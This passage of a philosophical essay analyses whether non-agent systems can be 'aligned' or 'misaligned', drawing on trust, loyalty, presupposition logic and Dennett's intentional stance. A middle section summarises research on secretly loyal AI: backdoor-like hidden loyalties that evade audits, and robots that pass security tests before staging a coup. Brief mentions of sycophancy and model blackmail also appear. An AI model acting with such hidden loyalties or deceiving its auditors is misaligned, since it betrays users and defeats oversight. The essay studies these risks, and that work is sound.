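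Zanotti and colleagues argue instead that the notion of trustworthy AI serves to cover qualities beyond accurate results, such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy. They propose separate notions of trust for people and for AI. In both, the trusted party must be reliable, but reliability alone isn't enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable. Someone who climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it depends on the colleague's grip and on the colleague's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. A diagnostic program has no obligations, but its developers can build in fairness, and people can oversee its use.

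Their main example is a program that detects skin cancer very well in testing but does worse on dark skin. This example is weaker than they suggest, since a program that misses cancers in some patients is simply less reliable for those patients. Opacity is a better example, because if nobody can reconstruct how a program reached a wrong diagnosis, it may be unclear who is responsible, and a high rate of correct diagnoses doesn't remove that problem. In a footnote, they also allow for treating trust in AI as a metaphor, which would make calling AI trustworthy literally false but still useful.

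The two sides are closer than the word "nonsense" suggests. Zanotti and colleagues assume, like Ryan, that current AI has no motives or moral obligations, and their proposal doesn't require a program to be capable of betrayal. The two sides still disagree about whether to use the word "trust" for a further notion, which Zanotti and colleagues defend as useful to regulators. The debate produced a good case that one kind of trust is out of place with such machines, but not that every other use of the word is a mistake.

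The argument about alignment has the same gap. Even if a search engine can't be misaligned in a sense that involves goals, it might still be misaligned in another sense that people have good reason to use.

### "AI loyalty" and secret loyalties

Some writers go further and call AI systems loyal, using a definition that doesn't require attachment. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) count a system as loyal to the degree that its design puts users' interests first and minimizes and discloses conflicts of interest. For instance, a shopper may assume that a product search returns the best value when it favors whatever earns the developer most. In *AI Loyalty by Design*, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2022) ask, "for whom does an AI system work?"

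In the earlier paper, Aguirre and colleagues suggest that a machine's loyalty could be stronger than a doctor's or lawyer's, because the machine presumably has no salary, pride or other interest to compete with the user's. But Kleinig's account implies that something with no interests can't be loyal at all, however well it serves, because it can't sacrifice anything for anyone. They differ because Aguirre and colleagues start from the legal duties of professionals, where the main danger is a conflict of interest. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes a similar legal view, arguing that AI agents built by for-profit companies might not be self-serving, but that by default they lack, at least toward their users, the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents.

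An AI can also go too far in serving one person. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has accidentally arranged dinner with both his wife and the secretary-general on the same evening, and his AI assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. They respond that true loyalty would reflect the user's own values, including his consideration for other people. Defined this way, "loyal" means very nearly the same as "aligned with the user", and they describe the problem of loyalty as a special case of alignment.

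Disloyalty in their sense is only a special case of misalignment because it requires a rival interest. They distinguish a system that makes a poor choice so that its creator gets a kickback from one whose user's interests were not specified well enough. The search engine that ranks by clicks is an underspecified case. It serves no rival interest, but it is still misaligned on a behavior-based definition.

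More recent work concerns loyalties that someone planted deliberately. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems "singularly loyal" to them. It also describes heads of AI projects who build secretly loyal systems, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the *principal*, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Kwon and colleagues say that researchers can already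 train such loyalties into openly available models as demonstrations, and that these can evade audits that examine only a model's inputs and outputs.

This definition doesn't mention goals or attachment. In the simplest kind of secret loyalty, an attacker chooses both the trigger and the response in advance. For example, a model might recommend a certain bank whenever a question contains a certain phrase, which takes hardly more agency than a thermostat has. In the most sophisticated kind, the model judges for itself when and how to help its principal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* uses a stricter definition, which requires that the AI "covertly pursues goals on behalf of a specific actor". The bank example meets it only if recommending the bank amounts to pursuing a goal. As a technical term, "loyal" therefore has competing goal-based and behavior-based definitions,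 just as "aligned" does.

According to a remark in the discussion around the LessWrong post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, loyalty is difficult to apply to applications built on language models because they lack the continuity of a person. This is a fair point about loyalty in Kleinig's sense, since a lasting attachment requires something that lasts. It has less force against the post's own definition, which requires a system to advance its principal's interests while this stays hidden from others with a legitimate role, such as the developer. A model could do that separately in each conversation, even without continuity between them.

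### How far the comparison goes

Alignment, like loyalty, is always with or to someone. A secretly loyal model can be aligned with its principal and misaligned with its users, much as a spy is loyal to one country and disloyal to another. Both also depend on what would happen in situations that may never arise, so a good record so far doesn't establish either one. Fletcher asks what someone would do if a competitor beckoned, and Carlsmith's notion of full alignment covers inputs that a system may never receive.

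However, alignment doesn't require attachment. A human assistant who does what her employer wants purely for the pay is aligned on Christiano's definition, because she is trying to do what he wants, but Kleinig wouldn't call her loyal. Misalignment doesn't require wrongdoing, either. If a guard dog abandons the house for a steak, its aims no longer match its owner's, even if the dog has done nothing morally wrong.

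A thermostat can't be loyal or treacherous because it has no attachments and can't wrong anyone. It can still have the direction and firmness that loyalty involves. Under a locked cover, it keeps the room at the temperature chosen by the person with the key, and the lodger can't change the setting. The features that alignment shares with loyalty are therefore ones a non-agent can have, so the comparison gives little support to the view that only agents can be aligned or misaligned. A better argument for that view would rely on the word "trying" in Christiano's definition, and would explain why a thermostat isn't trying to keep the room at 20 degrees.

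## What "neither aligned nor misaligned" can mean

In chapter 10 of the *Categories*, Aristotle called blindness a *privation*, the absence of something that ought to be there. He held that a creature is blind only if it lacks sight at a time when by nature it should have it. On this view, a newborn kitten that is too young to see is neither blind nor sighted, and a kind of animal that never has teeth isn't toothless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes* lists this chapter among his remarks relevant to category mistakes.

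"The thermostat is neither aligned nor misaligned" might mean something similar. What a thermostat should have would have to depend on its designers' intentions rather than on nature. But this reading supports the agency condition less than one might expect. Suppose a thing is misaligned when its designers meant it to fit people's wishes and it doesn't. A stone in a field is then neither aligned nor misaligned, because nobody meant it to fit anything. The search engine that ranks pages by clicks is misaligned whether or not it has goals, because it is less useful than its designers meant it to be.

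Aristotle distinguished privations, such as blindness, from plain denials. One of "He sits" and "He does not sit" is always true and the other false. But he held that a creature too young to see is neither blind nor sighted. So something can be neither aligned nor misaligned only if "misaligned" means more than "not aligned", as "blind" means more than "not sighted".

### What the word takes for granted

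Modern philosophers usually approach such cases through *presupposition*, meaning something that a sentence takes for granted. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege argued that "Kepler died in misery" takes for granted, but doesn't assert, that the name "Kepler" refers to someone. If the sentence asserted this, its denial would be "Kepler did not die in misery, or the name refers to nobody", and people don't understand the denial that way. In 1950 the British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that if France has no king, the question of whether "The king of France is bald" is true or false doesn't arise.

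Presuppositions can be recognized because they usually remain when a sentence is negated, turned into a question or put in an if-clause. "George stopped smoking", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presupposes that George used to smoke. So do "George hasn't stopped smoking", "Has George stopped smoking?" and "If George has stopped smoking, his doctor will be pleased." The presupposition disappears if the speaker raises it first, as in "If George used to smoke, he has stopped."

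The philosopher Manuel García-Carpintero describes another test in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in a review of Ofra Magidor's 2013 book on category mistakes. When someone says "It was John who robbed the bank", a listener can object, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that someone robbed the bank." The same objection would sound strange if made to the claim that John did it, because that claim is the point of the sentence rather than its background.

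If "The thermostat is misaligned" presupposes that the thermostat has goals, all of these should take the goals for granted too:

- "The thermostat isn't misaligned."
- "Is the thermostat misaligned?"
- "If the thermostat is misaligned, we should replace it."

"If thermostats have goals, this one is misaligned" should not.

Someone who learned the word from Christiano's definition may well hear the sentences as presupposing goals, and could object, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that thermostats had goals." But a heating engineer who calls a thermostat misaligned because it switches off three degrees too early would find that objection baffling. She and her colleagues, who check each tool use by an AI agent, could comfortably say, "We have no idea whether this agent has goals, but this payment is misaligned," which should sound wrong if the word presupposes goals. So the tests show what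 particular speakers take for granted, which varies from speaker to speaker.

The definitions do seem to share a weaker presupposition, that there is some standard that the thing could fail to meet. On any of them, it sounds odd to say "I have no idea whether anyone wants anything from this stone, but it is misaligned."

### Three analyses of a system without goals

If goals do matter to the meaning of "misaligned", they could matter in several ways. Let G stand for "the system has goals", A for "the system is aligned" and M for "the system is misaligned". The table gives the results for a system without goals, such as a stone, so G is false throughout.

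| Analysis | A: "It is aligned" | M: "It is misaligned" | "It is neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Strawson: A and M both presuppose G | No truth value | No truth value | No truth value, if "not" has its ordinary meaning |
| (b) Russell: A means "It has goals and they match people's wishes"; M means "It has goals and they do not match" | False | False | True |
| (c) Dung: M means "not A" | False | True | False |

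Of these philosophers, only Dung wrote about stones and alignment, and only by implication. Strawson and Bertrand Russell disagreed about the king of France, and the first two rows apply their views to "aligned" and "misaligned".

### The trouble with truth-value gaps

A statement that is meaningful but neither true nor false has a *truth-value gap*. Analysis (a) seems the natural choice for people who think calling a stone aligned or misaligned is a category error, since it lets them say that the question of alignment doesn't arise. But it also makes their own conclusion hard for them to state.

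To see why, we need rules for combining statements that may lack a truth value. The logician Stephen Kleene supplied a standard set, which uses three values: true, false and undefined. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves undefined unchanged. "P and Q" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one part is false, and undefined otherwise.

"The stone is neither aligned nor misaligned" means "not A and not M". On analysis (a), A and M are both undefined, so "not A" and "not M" are undefined, and so is their conjunction. Someone who says that the stone is neither has therefore not said anything true. The result is the same in Kleene's stricter version, in which one undefined part always makes the whole undefined.

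Another treatment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Richmond Thomason, doesn't help either. It assigns "true" or "false" arbitrarily to each category mistake, in every possible combination, and counts a sentence built from them as true only if it is true under every assignment. "Neither" is true when A and M are both assigned "false" but false when A is assigned "true", so it still lacks a truth value. The result is worse if we require each assignment to make exactly one of A and M true, because "neither" is then always false.

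The speaker needs a second kind of negation, usually called *external*, in which "It is not true that P" is true when P is either false or undefined. "It is not true that the stone is aligned, and it is not true that it is misaligned" is then true, because both halves are. People seem to use "not" this way occasionally, as in "The king of France isn't bald, because there is no king of France." But "not" now has two meanings. A manager who complains that a trading program is not aligned is using ordinary negation, while a philosopher who says that a stone is not aligned is using external negation. Someone who doesn't know which is meant may hear the philosopher's remark as a complaint.

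Speakers can also use "not" to reject a word. In the encyclopedia's example, "Jill is not happy, she is elated!", the speaker rejects "happy" as too weak but still means that Jill is in good spirits. "The stone isn't misaligned, it's a stone" could reject "misaligned" in a similar way. That would suit the category-error argument, which is about the use of a word. But "neither" would then be a refusal to describe the stone in these terms, rather than a third description alongside "aligned" and "misaligned".

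The philosopher Timothy Williamson raises a deeper objection to gaps. Two principles about truth seem undeniable. The claim that the stone is misaligned is true if and only if the stone is misaligned, and it is false if and only if the stone is not misaligned. Now suppose the claim is neither true nor false. Because it isn't true, the first principle implies that the stone is not misaligned. Because it isn't false, the second implies that it is not the case that the stone is not misaligned, which contradicts the first conclusion.

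Defenders of gaps have to restrict the usual principles about truth, and García-Carpintero thinks they can. He considers someone who says "This is red" while pointing at nothing. This claim is not true, so the left side of "The claim is true if and only if this is red" is false. The right side has no truth value, so the principle fails in this case, although it holds in ordinary ones. In his view, Williamson's argument works only for people who already reject gaps. That seems right, so the argument doesn't refute analysis (a). But the analysis needs a special "not" and an exception to the usual principles just to let someone say that a stone is neither aligned nor misaligned.

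### "Neither" without a gap

Russell's analysis avoids these complications. In 1905 he argued that "The king of France is bald" asserts, among other things, that there is a king of France. Since there isn't one, the sentence is false. "The king of France is not bald" can mean that there is a king who isn't bald, which is also false, or that it is not the case that there is a bald king, which is true. Both readings use the same "not", applied to different parts of the sentence.

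Mathematicians use "prime" and "composite" in this way. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A composite number is a whole number greater than 1 that is also divisible by some other whole number. The number 1 is neither, because both definitions require a number greater than 1. The sentences "1 is prime" and "1 is composite" are therefore both false, rather than lacking a truth value.

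In analysis (b), "has goals" corresponds to "greater than 1". If goals always either match people's wishes or fail to match them, then exactly one of A and M is true when a system has goals, and both are false when it has none. "Neither aligned nor misaligned" is then true of exactly the systems without goals.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* defines alignment by comparing an AI's reward function with people's true welfare. A stone doesn't use a reward function, so by this definition it isn't misaligned. It isn't aligned either, if being aligned means using a reward function that agrees with people's welfare.

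So "neither" is a coherent verdict, and it needs no unusual logic. But analysis (b) makes the agency condition true by including "has goals" in both definitions, without giving a reason to include it. People who reject the condition could instead define "aligned" as "Someone intended it to behave in a certain way, and it does", and "misaligned" as "Someone intended it to behave in a certain way, and it doesn't." The stone in the field is still neither, because nobody intended it to behave in any particular way, while the thermostat is aligned and the search engine is misaligned. Critics of the agency condition can thus accept "neither" for stones without accepting it for software.

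### When "misaligned" means "not aligned"

On Dung's definition, as Thorstad reports it, a misaligned model is one that is not aligned, so no model can be neither. A model that was neither would have to be both aligned and not aligned, which is a contradiction. If the definition applied to everything, a stone would be misaligned.

Dung can reply that he was defining the word only for models, and a stone isn't a model. That restriction is reasonable, just as it's reasonable to define odd and even for whole numbers and not for spoons, but the same problem arises for some models. Suppose someone forecasts the weather with a table of average monthly temperatures copied from an almanac. The table is a crude model. It pursues no goals, has no values and optimizes nothing, so it isn't aligned on Dung's definition and must be misaligned, even if it does everything its owner wants.

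The main problem with this usage is that "misaligned" no longer indicates what a system is likely to do. The word applies to a table because it pursues nothing, and to an agent plotting against its owner because of what it pursues. Anyone who infers from "misaligned" that a system will resist correction or seek power needs to exclude the table. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking, as Thorstad restates it, excludes the table by referring to systems that are misaligned and also "relevantly powerful and agentic". Because agency is a separate condition, the argument doesn't depend on whether a table or a stone counts as misaligned. So defining "misaligned" as "not aligned" is harmless when people state the other conditions, but the definition makes those conditions easy to forget.

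### Magidor on why category mistakes sound odd

Analysis (b) doesn't explain why "The stone is misaligned" sounds odd when an ordinary falsehood such as "Paris is in Spain" doesn't. For decades most philosophers followed Ryle and explained the oddness by saying that category mistakes have no meaning.

In *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, Magidor (2016) restates her case against this tradition. She holds that category mistakes are grammatical, meaningful, and true or false like other statements. They sound odd because they presuppose something the people in the conversation don't accept. "Two is green", for example, presupposes that the number two has a color. On her view, a failed presupposition makes a remark inappropriate, but the remark is still true or false.

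Some of her evidence that category mistakes have meaning comes from speech reports. "John said that the number two is green" is an ordinary sentence that could easily be true, which is hard to explain if "the number two is green" means nothing. Whether a sentence sounds odd can also depend on context. "The thing I am thinking about is green" sounds fine if the speaker is thinking about a pen and odd if everyone knows the speaker is thinking about a number, but the sentence means the same in both cases.

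Magidor's most useful example for alignment is "Space-time is curved." She suggests that this would have sounded like a typical category mistake before the theory of relativity, even though it was true. If she is right, a sentence can sound odd because of what people assume about its subject, and they may be wrong. "The language model is misaligned" could sound absurd to someone who takes for granted that language models have no goals, and still be true. Magidor also notes that "This rock is thinking about the theory of relativity" sounds less odd than the same remark about a number, and she explains this by how easily listeners can go along with the assumption. That would fit the test cases, where people balk at calling a stone misaligned but hardly notice when a search engine is called misaligned.

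She also argues that these presuppositions are narrower than they seem. In her view, "prime" presupposes only that its subject is prime or composite, not that it is a number. A mathematician can announce that polynomials, too, are prime or composite, and then call a particular polynomial prime without sounding odd, even though everyone still agrees that polynomials aren't numbers.

Someone could similarly say, "Search engines, as well as agents, can be aligned or misaligned, and this one is misaligned." Listeners may disagree, but they don't first have to accept that the engine is an agent, so by Magidor's test "misaligned" doesn't presuppose agency. A defender of the agency condition can reply that the speaker has changed the sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for a similar change with "prime", which Williamson has applied to conditions in general, perhaps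 in a different but related sense.

One objection to her account is that it doesn't explain what is special about category mistakes. "George stopped smoking", said of a man who never smoked, also has a failed presupposition, but it doesn't sound like nonsense. Her proposal about "prime" also has a difficulty with the number 1. "One is prime" sounds false rather than odd, although 1 is neither prime nor composite. This may be because few listeners have that fact in mind.

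García-Carpintero accepts that category mistakes involve failed presuppositions but isn't persuaded that they have truth values. Magidor says that they are "presumably" false, and he asks why we should presume this. Nobody knows whether the climber George Mallory reached the summit of Everest, but we understand what it would take for that to be true or false. García-Carpintero can't see how anyone could find out that "Two is green" is false, except by deciding to call it false. Magidor replies in her book that assigning truth values is an attempt to describe the world as it is. He also points out that she accepts that some other sentences are neither true nor false, such as those containing names that refer to nothing, and doubts that her arguments would allow these exceptions.

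The complaint about arbitrariness has less force for alignment than for green numbers. If "misaligned" means "has goals that do not match", it is not arbitrary to call "The stone is misaligned" false, because the stone has no goals. Adding Magidor's account to analysis (b) can then explain why the sentence also sounds odd. But this combination weakens the charge of a category error. Someone who calls a search engine misaligned has, at worst, said something false because of a mistaken assumption about search engines, which evidence about how they work could correct.

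### Partly aligned, borderline and unknown

People sometimes say "neither" when they mean that a system is partly aligned. Ngo and colleagues define a goal as aligned to the extent that it matches widespread human preferences about how AI should behave, and misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with aligned goals. They also allow a system to learn several goals, some aligned and some misaligned, which may interact like a person's conflicting drives. A chat assistant might aim both to give correct answers and to please the user, and these goals conflict when the user is wrong. Such an assistant is partly aligned and partly misaligned. Aristotle would have compared it to grey, which lies between black and white. A stone has no goals, so it is neither aligned nor misaligned in the way that the number two is neither black nor white, without being anywhere between them.

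Treating alignment as a matter of degree also helps with a weakness in analysis (b), which doesn't specify how many of a system's goals have to match. If a single imperfect goal is enough for misalignment, nearly all agents will be misaligned. Thorstad remarks that a system would then be misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

An agent with goals can also be neither aligned nor misaligned in some respect, without being partly both. Suppose an assistant has a settled preference for "begin" over "start", and nobody cares which it uses. This goal doesn't match or conflict with anyone's wishes. In a related case that Carlsmith describes, an asteroid strikes near a robot, and there may be no answer to whether its designers intended it to react as it does, because they never considered asteroids. The robot could be fully an agent, but there is no intention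 to compare its reaction with.

A borderline case is different again. Whether something has goals may be vague, like whether a man of middling height is tall. Suppose that a base language model is a borderline case, and that its goals, if it has any, clearly conflict with what people want. The model is then misaligned if we count it as having goals and neither if we don't, but "aligned" is false either way. Someone who calls the model "neither" has therefore counted it as having no goals, when they may have meant only that the case is unclear. Analysis (a) makes this confusion easier, because many philosophers hold that borderline statements such as "John is tall" also lack a truth value. On analysis (b), a stone is definitely neither, but the borderline model is not definitely neither.

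Finally, we may not know whether a system is aligned, misaligned or neither. When Carlsmith left GPT-3 undecided, he was commenting on the evidence, and his comment is compatible with all three. Calling a system "neither" is a claim about the system itself, and on analysis (b) it requires evidence that the system has no goals. Failing to find goals is evidence of this only to the extent that the search would have found them if they were there.

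## The intentional stance as a test of when alignment talk applies

People looking for goals in a system need a criterion for what counts as having one, and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one that doesn't require examining the system's internal workings. On his account, a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict a wide range of its behavior by assuming that it has them. If he is right, we can find out whether a search engine has goals by checking how well that assumption predicts its behavior.

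### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He describes three ways, which he calls stances.

Predictions from the *physical stance* rely on the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, the player could trace the energy from each keystroke through the circuits until the computer prints its move, but there are far too many variables to follow. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer full of flood water won't work.

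Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores what the parts are made of and assumes that each part does its job. A player who knows the program can follow its instructions and see which move they produce. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the simpler example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at the time it is set for, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock breaks or someone fills it with liquid helium.

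A player who takes the *intentional stance* treats the computer as a rational agent. The player asks what the computer wants, such as checkmate, and what information it has about the board, then works out its most reasonable move. ("Intentional" here is a philosopher's term for states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires, and doesn't mean "deliberate".) Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to look for the computer's best move. This method often leaves several candidates, but it rules out most legal moves. It fails when the computer plays badly.

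### Running the test on three systems

Dennett was writing about belief and desire, not alignment, but his stances suggest a test. "Aligned" and "misaligned" apply to a system if we can predict its behavior better, or with less effort, by treating it as having goals than by describing its design, and neither term applies if the description of its design works just as well.

The thermostat fails this test. From the design stance, it turns the heating on below the set temperature and off above it. From the intentional stance, it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder and that turning on the boiler will help. Both descriptions predict the same behavior unless the boiler breaks, and the first is shorter. If the boiler breaks, something that wanted a warm room might look for another source of heat, but the thermostat leaves its switch closed. We could avoid the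 wrong prediction by supposing that the thermostat knows only about the switch, but then we would be using our knowledge of its design to decide what it believes.

The search engine that ranks pages by clicks also fails the test, at least in its simplest form. We predict the same ranking whether we say the engine "wants clicks and thinks people will click on this lurid page" or "sorts pages by how likely people are to click on them". If the engine wanted clicks, we might expect it to give a slightly unhelpful answer now and then, so that people search again and click more. An engine that scores each page separately for each query won't do that, but we can only predict this from its design. Under the test, then, the engine is neither aligned nor misaligned, although it counts as misaligned under behavior-based definitions.

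By contrast, suppose a user asks a chat assistant for a dinner menu and mentions that one guest is vegan. If we treat the assistant as wanting to help and knowing what vegans eat, we can predict that it will leave out the cheese or offer a substitute. The details of its design are little help here. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a theory of a large neural network would be an unstructured catalogue of billions of connection strengths, and that the only way to predict the network's output from the catalogue is to run the network. His conclusion that no tractable theory is possible even in principle goes further than his argument supports, since researchers have found some simpler regularities inside these models. But nobody can currently predict the menu from the network's internals.

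A less detailed design description is that developers trained the assistant to write answers that people like. This also predicts the vegan menu, but to apply it we have to work out what a well-informed person who wanted to help would write, which means using the intentional stance again.

Being hard to understand isn't enough for the assistant to pass the test. A neural network that forecasts the weather can be just as hard to understand, but supposing that it wants something doesn't help us predict whether it will forecast rain.

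### The lectern that wants to stay put

If a thing had beliefs whenever we could predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent, almost anything would have beliefs. Dennett raises this problem with the example of the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

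He replies that the stance adds no predictive power here. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and some computers, the stance lets us predict things we couldn't have predicted otherwise.

This reply excludes the stone as well as the lectern and, if we apply it strictly, the thermostat too for anyone who knows how thermostats work. Dennett is less strict. He calls the thermostat a degenerate case but, "going along with the gag", still grants it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. He sees "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. The test for alignment talk is therefore stricter than his own definition.

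Dennett's account of how a thermostat could be improved helps explain why the test draws the line where it does. A simple thermostat's mechanism could also control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. Dennett imagines adding an eye that notices shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating. It also gives the device more ways to detect that the room is cold and to warm it, so its mechanisms take longer to list, though "it wants the room to be warm" remains an equally short description.

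*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* turns this point into a further requirement, the "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical or physiological mechanism covers all of these behaviors and nothing else. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A single mechanism produces a thermostat's behavior, so mentioning a goal unifies nothing, and the same is true of an engine that only sorts pages by a score.

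### Whether the verdict depends on who is predicting

A tenant who knows nothing about thermostats may find it easiest to think of one as wanting the room to be warm, but an engineer has no need to. It would be strange if the thermostat were aligned for the tenant but neither aligned nor misaligned for the engineer. Dennett invited this worry in his first paper by writing that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. Ten years later he discouraged that reading, writing that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about whether it would succeed are "perfectly objective".

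The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged Dennett with an example about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement from the motion of particles. They don't need to think of us as having beliefs, so it seems that for them we are no more believers than a thermostat is for us. Dennett answers that these Martians would miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these movements have in common.

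The example also shows that the test has to consider the effort a prediction takes as well as its accuracy. Nobody could predict more accurately than the Martians, so even people would fail a test based on accuracy alone.

To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, prints six rectangles of 900 dots, each generated by a program that draws five black bars and then adds a certain amount of random noise. You could send someone a rectangle by listing every dot as black or white. If there isn't much noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is shorter. In the noisiest rectangle, the exceptions are so numerous that this saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars would therefore still be there even if creatures with different senses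 or interests overlooked them.

On this view, the tenant and the engineer needn't disagree about the thermostat. We can ask which of the available descriptions is shortest for a given accuracy, instead of which one each of them finds easier. Mathematical versions of the test try to make that question precise. But finding a pattern isn't enough to show that a system has goals. "It sorts pages by predicted clicks" also describes a real pattern in a search engine's results, without mentioning wanting anything. To support a claim that a system is aligned or misaligned, a description in terms of goals has to do better than rivals like this one.

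Even then, two sets of goals might fit the system's behavior equally well. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person can be about equally good and better than any others, and that there may then be no further fact about which is correct. Suppose we can predict an assistant equally well by assuming that it wants to benefit users or that it wants their approval. If that were true in every situation, Dennett would have to say that nothing settles which goal the assistant has, and so perhaps nothing settles whether it is aligned. That is unlikely, because these two goals conflict whenever the truth is unwelcome.

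### Whether useful goal talk shows that a system has goals

*Instrumentalists* about goals hold that talk of goals is only a tool for prediction, and that there is no further fact about whether a system really has them. *Realists* hold that a system either has goals or doesn't, whether or not it is useful to talk as if it did. Many realists require an internal state that plays the role of a goal. Jerry Fodor held an extreme version of this view, on which beliefs are formulas in a language of thought, written in the brain. Dennett places himself between instrumentalism and Fodor's realism, and calls his view "mild realism".

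The best case for requiring internal states uses an example that goes back to the philosopher Ned Block. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a version in which someone stores a language model's answers to a very large set of inputs in a table, and a program looks up each question and returns the stored answer. If the model seemed to want to help people, so will the table, and the intentional stance will predict its answers equally well, with much less work than reading the table. So the table passes the test. Yet nothing in it seems to play the role of a goal, because no entry influences any other. Changing what a person wants changes how they act in many different situations, but to change the table's behavior that broadly, someone would have to rewrite its answers one at a time.

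This matters for alignment because people want to know what a system will do in untested situations. An assistant with a goal may pursue it in those situations, whereas the table has no entry for them.

Dennett's remarks about complexity suggest that the table is a poor guide to systems anyone could build. When engineers try to make a system more versatile, its internal complexity tends to grow much faster than its abilities, so a finite brain or machine can't become very versatile by storing every response separately. It needs a compact, flexible way of representing the world. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes something to realists, because they are treating predictive success as good evidence of a certain kind of internal organization.

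But Dennett denies that this organization has to match, item by item, the beliefs and desires we attribute. We can be sure there is a pattern in someone's behavior while doubting that there is a similar pattern in the brain. Smith and colleagues give an example from chess. A program that searches through possible moves might often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect this, although nothing in the program stands for discovered attacks and each one arises from a separate search. A realist could accept the example but point out that such programs usually also contain a formula for scoring positions, which plays something like the role of a goal.

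List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adopts Dennett's method but gives it a realist interpretation. He takes the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, especially if we can't explain the system without it, but not as what makes the system an agent. He compares it to a driving license, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't itself the ability to drive. Physicists likewise infer that gravity is real because they need it to explain what they observe. List's three conditions for free will are that the system is an agent, that it has alternatives to choose from, and that its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

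His interpretation handles the lookup table well. The table's helpful answers are evidence that it has a goal, but opening the program and finding only stored answers is stronger evidence that it doesn't. Dennett's definition makes it harder to explain why this discovery should matter, since treating the table as having a goal predicts its answers as well as before.

List also answers the objection that AI systems are "really" just algorithms. He argues that a description of a system's mechanism and a description of its goals can both be true at different levels, just as we can describe a person in terms of cells or goals. He thinks that whether AI systems have stable beliefs is largely an empirical question, and he aims to set out criteria rather than to show that any current system meets them. One weakness of his approach is that we may need the intentional stance only because we don't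 yet understand a system well enough. The argument from indispensability is stronger if the stance remains necessary after researchers learn more about the mechanism.

### A reply to debunking arguments about language models

Critics often try to explain away the appearance of beliefs and desires in language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of doing so.

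The "robustness strategy" treats a language model's failures as evidence that it lacks an ability. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student has memorized answers. Critics similarly suspect memorization when a small change to a puzzle makes a model fail. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it as well. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive text in chunks of several letters, so this is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People fail in odd ways too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, and we don't conclude that they can't reason.

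The "etiological strategy" is to explain the model's behavior by how it came about, and to argue that beliefs and desires are then unnecessary. Costa's explanation of blackmail as a likely continuation of a story is an example. Grzankowski and colleagues find that both strategies tend to assume their conclusions and that neither is decisive. They conclude that people may provisionally attribute beliefs and desires, which don't require much metaphysically, to chat assistants, while being much more careful about attributing consciousness.

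This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have refuted the attribution, but it leaves open how strong the evidence from appearance was. Freire and colleagues point to the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding because of superficial cues. The impression came from the users' habits of interpretation, and more fluent systems might strengthen it. People using the intentional stance can partly guard against this by writing down their predictions in advance and counting how many come true, without treating a feeling that the assistant cares about the user as a success.

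### Why the test is hard to run on language models

The vegan menu shows that it can be useful to treat an assistant as having a goal. To judge whether the assistant is aligned, we need to know which goal it has, and that is much harder. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain the difficulty in terms of what an agent wants, what it believes and what it does. If we know two of these, we can often infer the third. Dennett had noted in 1971 that we cannot infer that a man standing under a tree believes it is raining unless we also know that he wants to stay dry.

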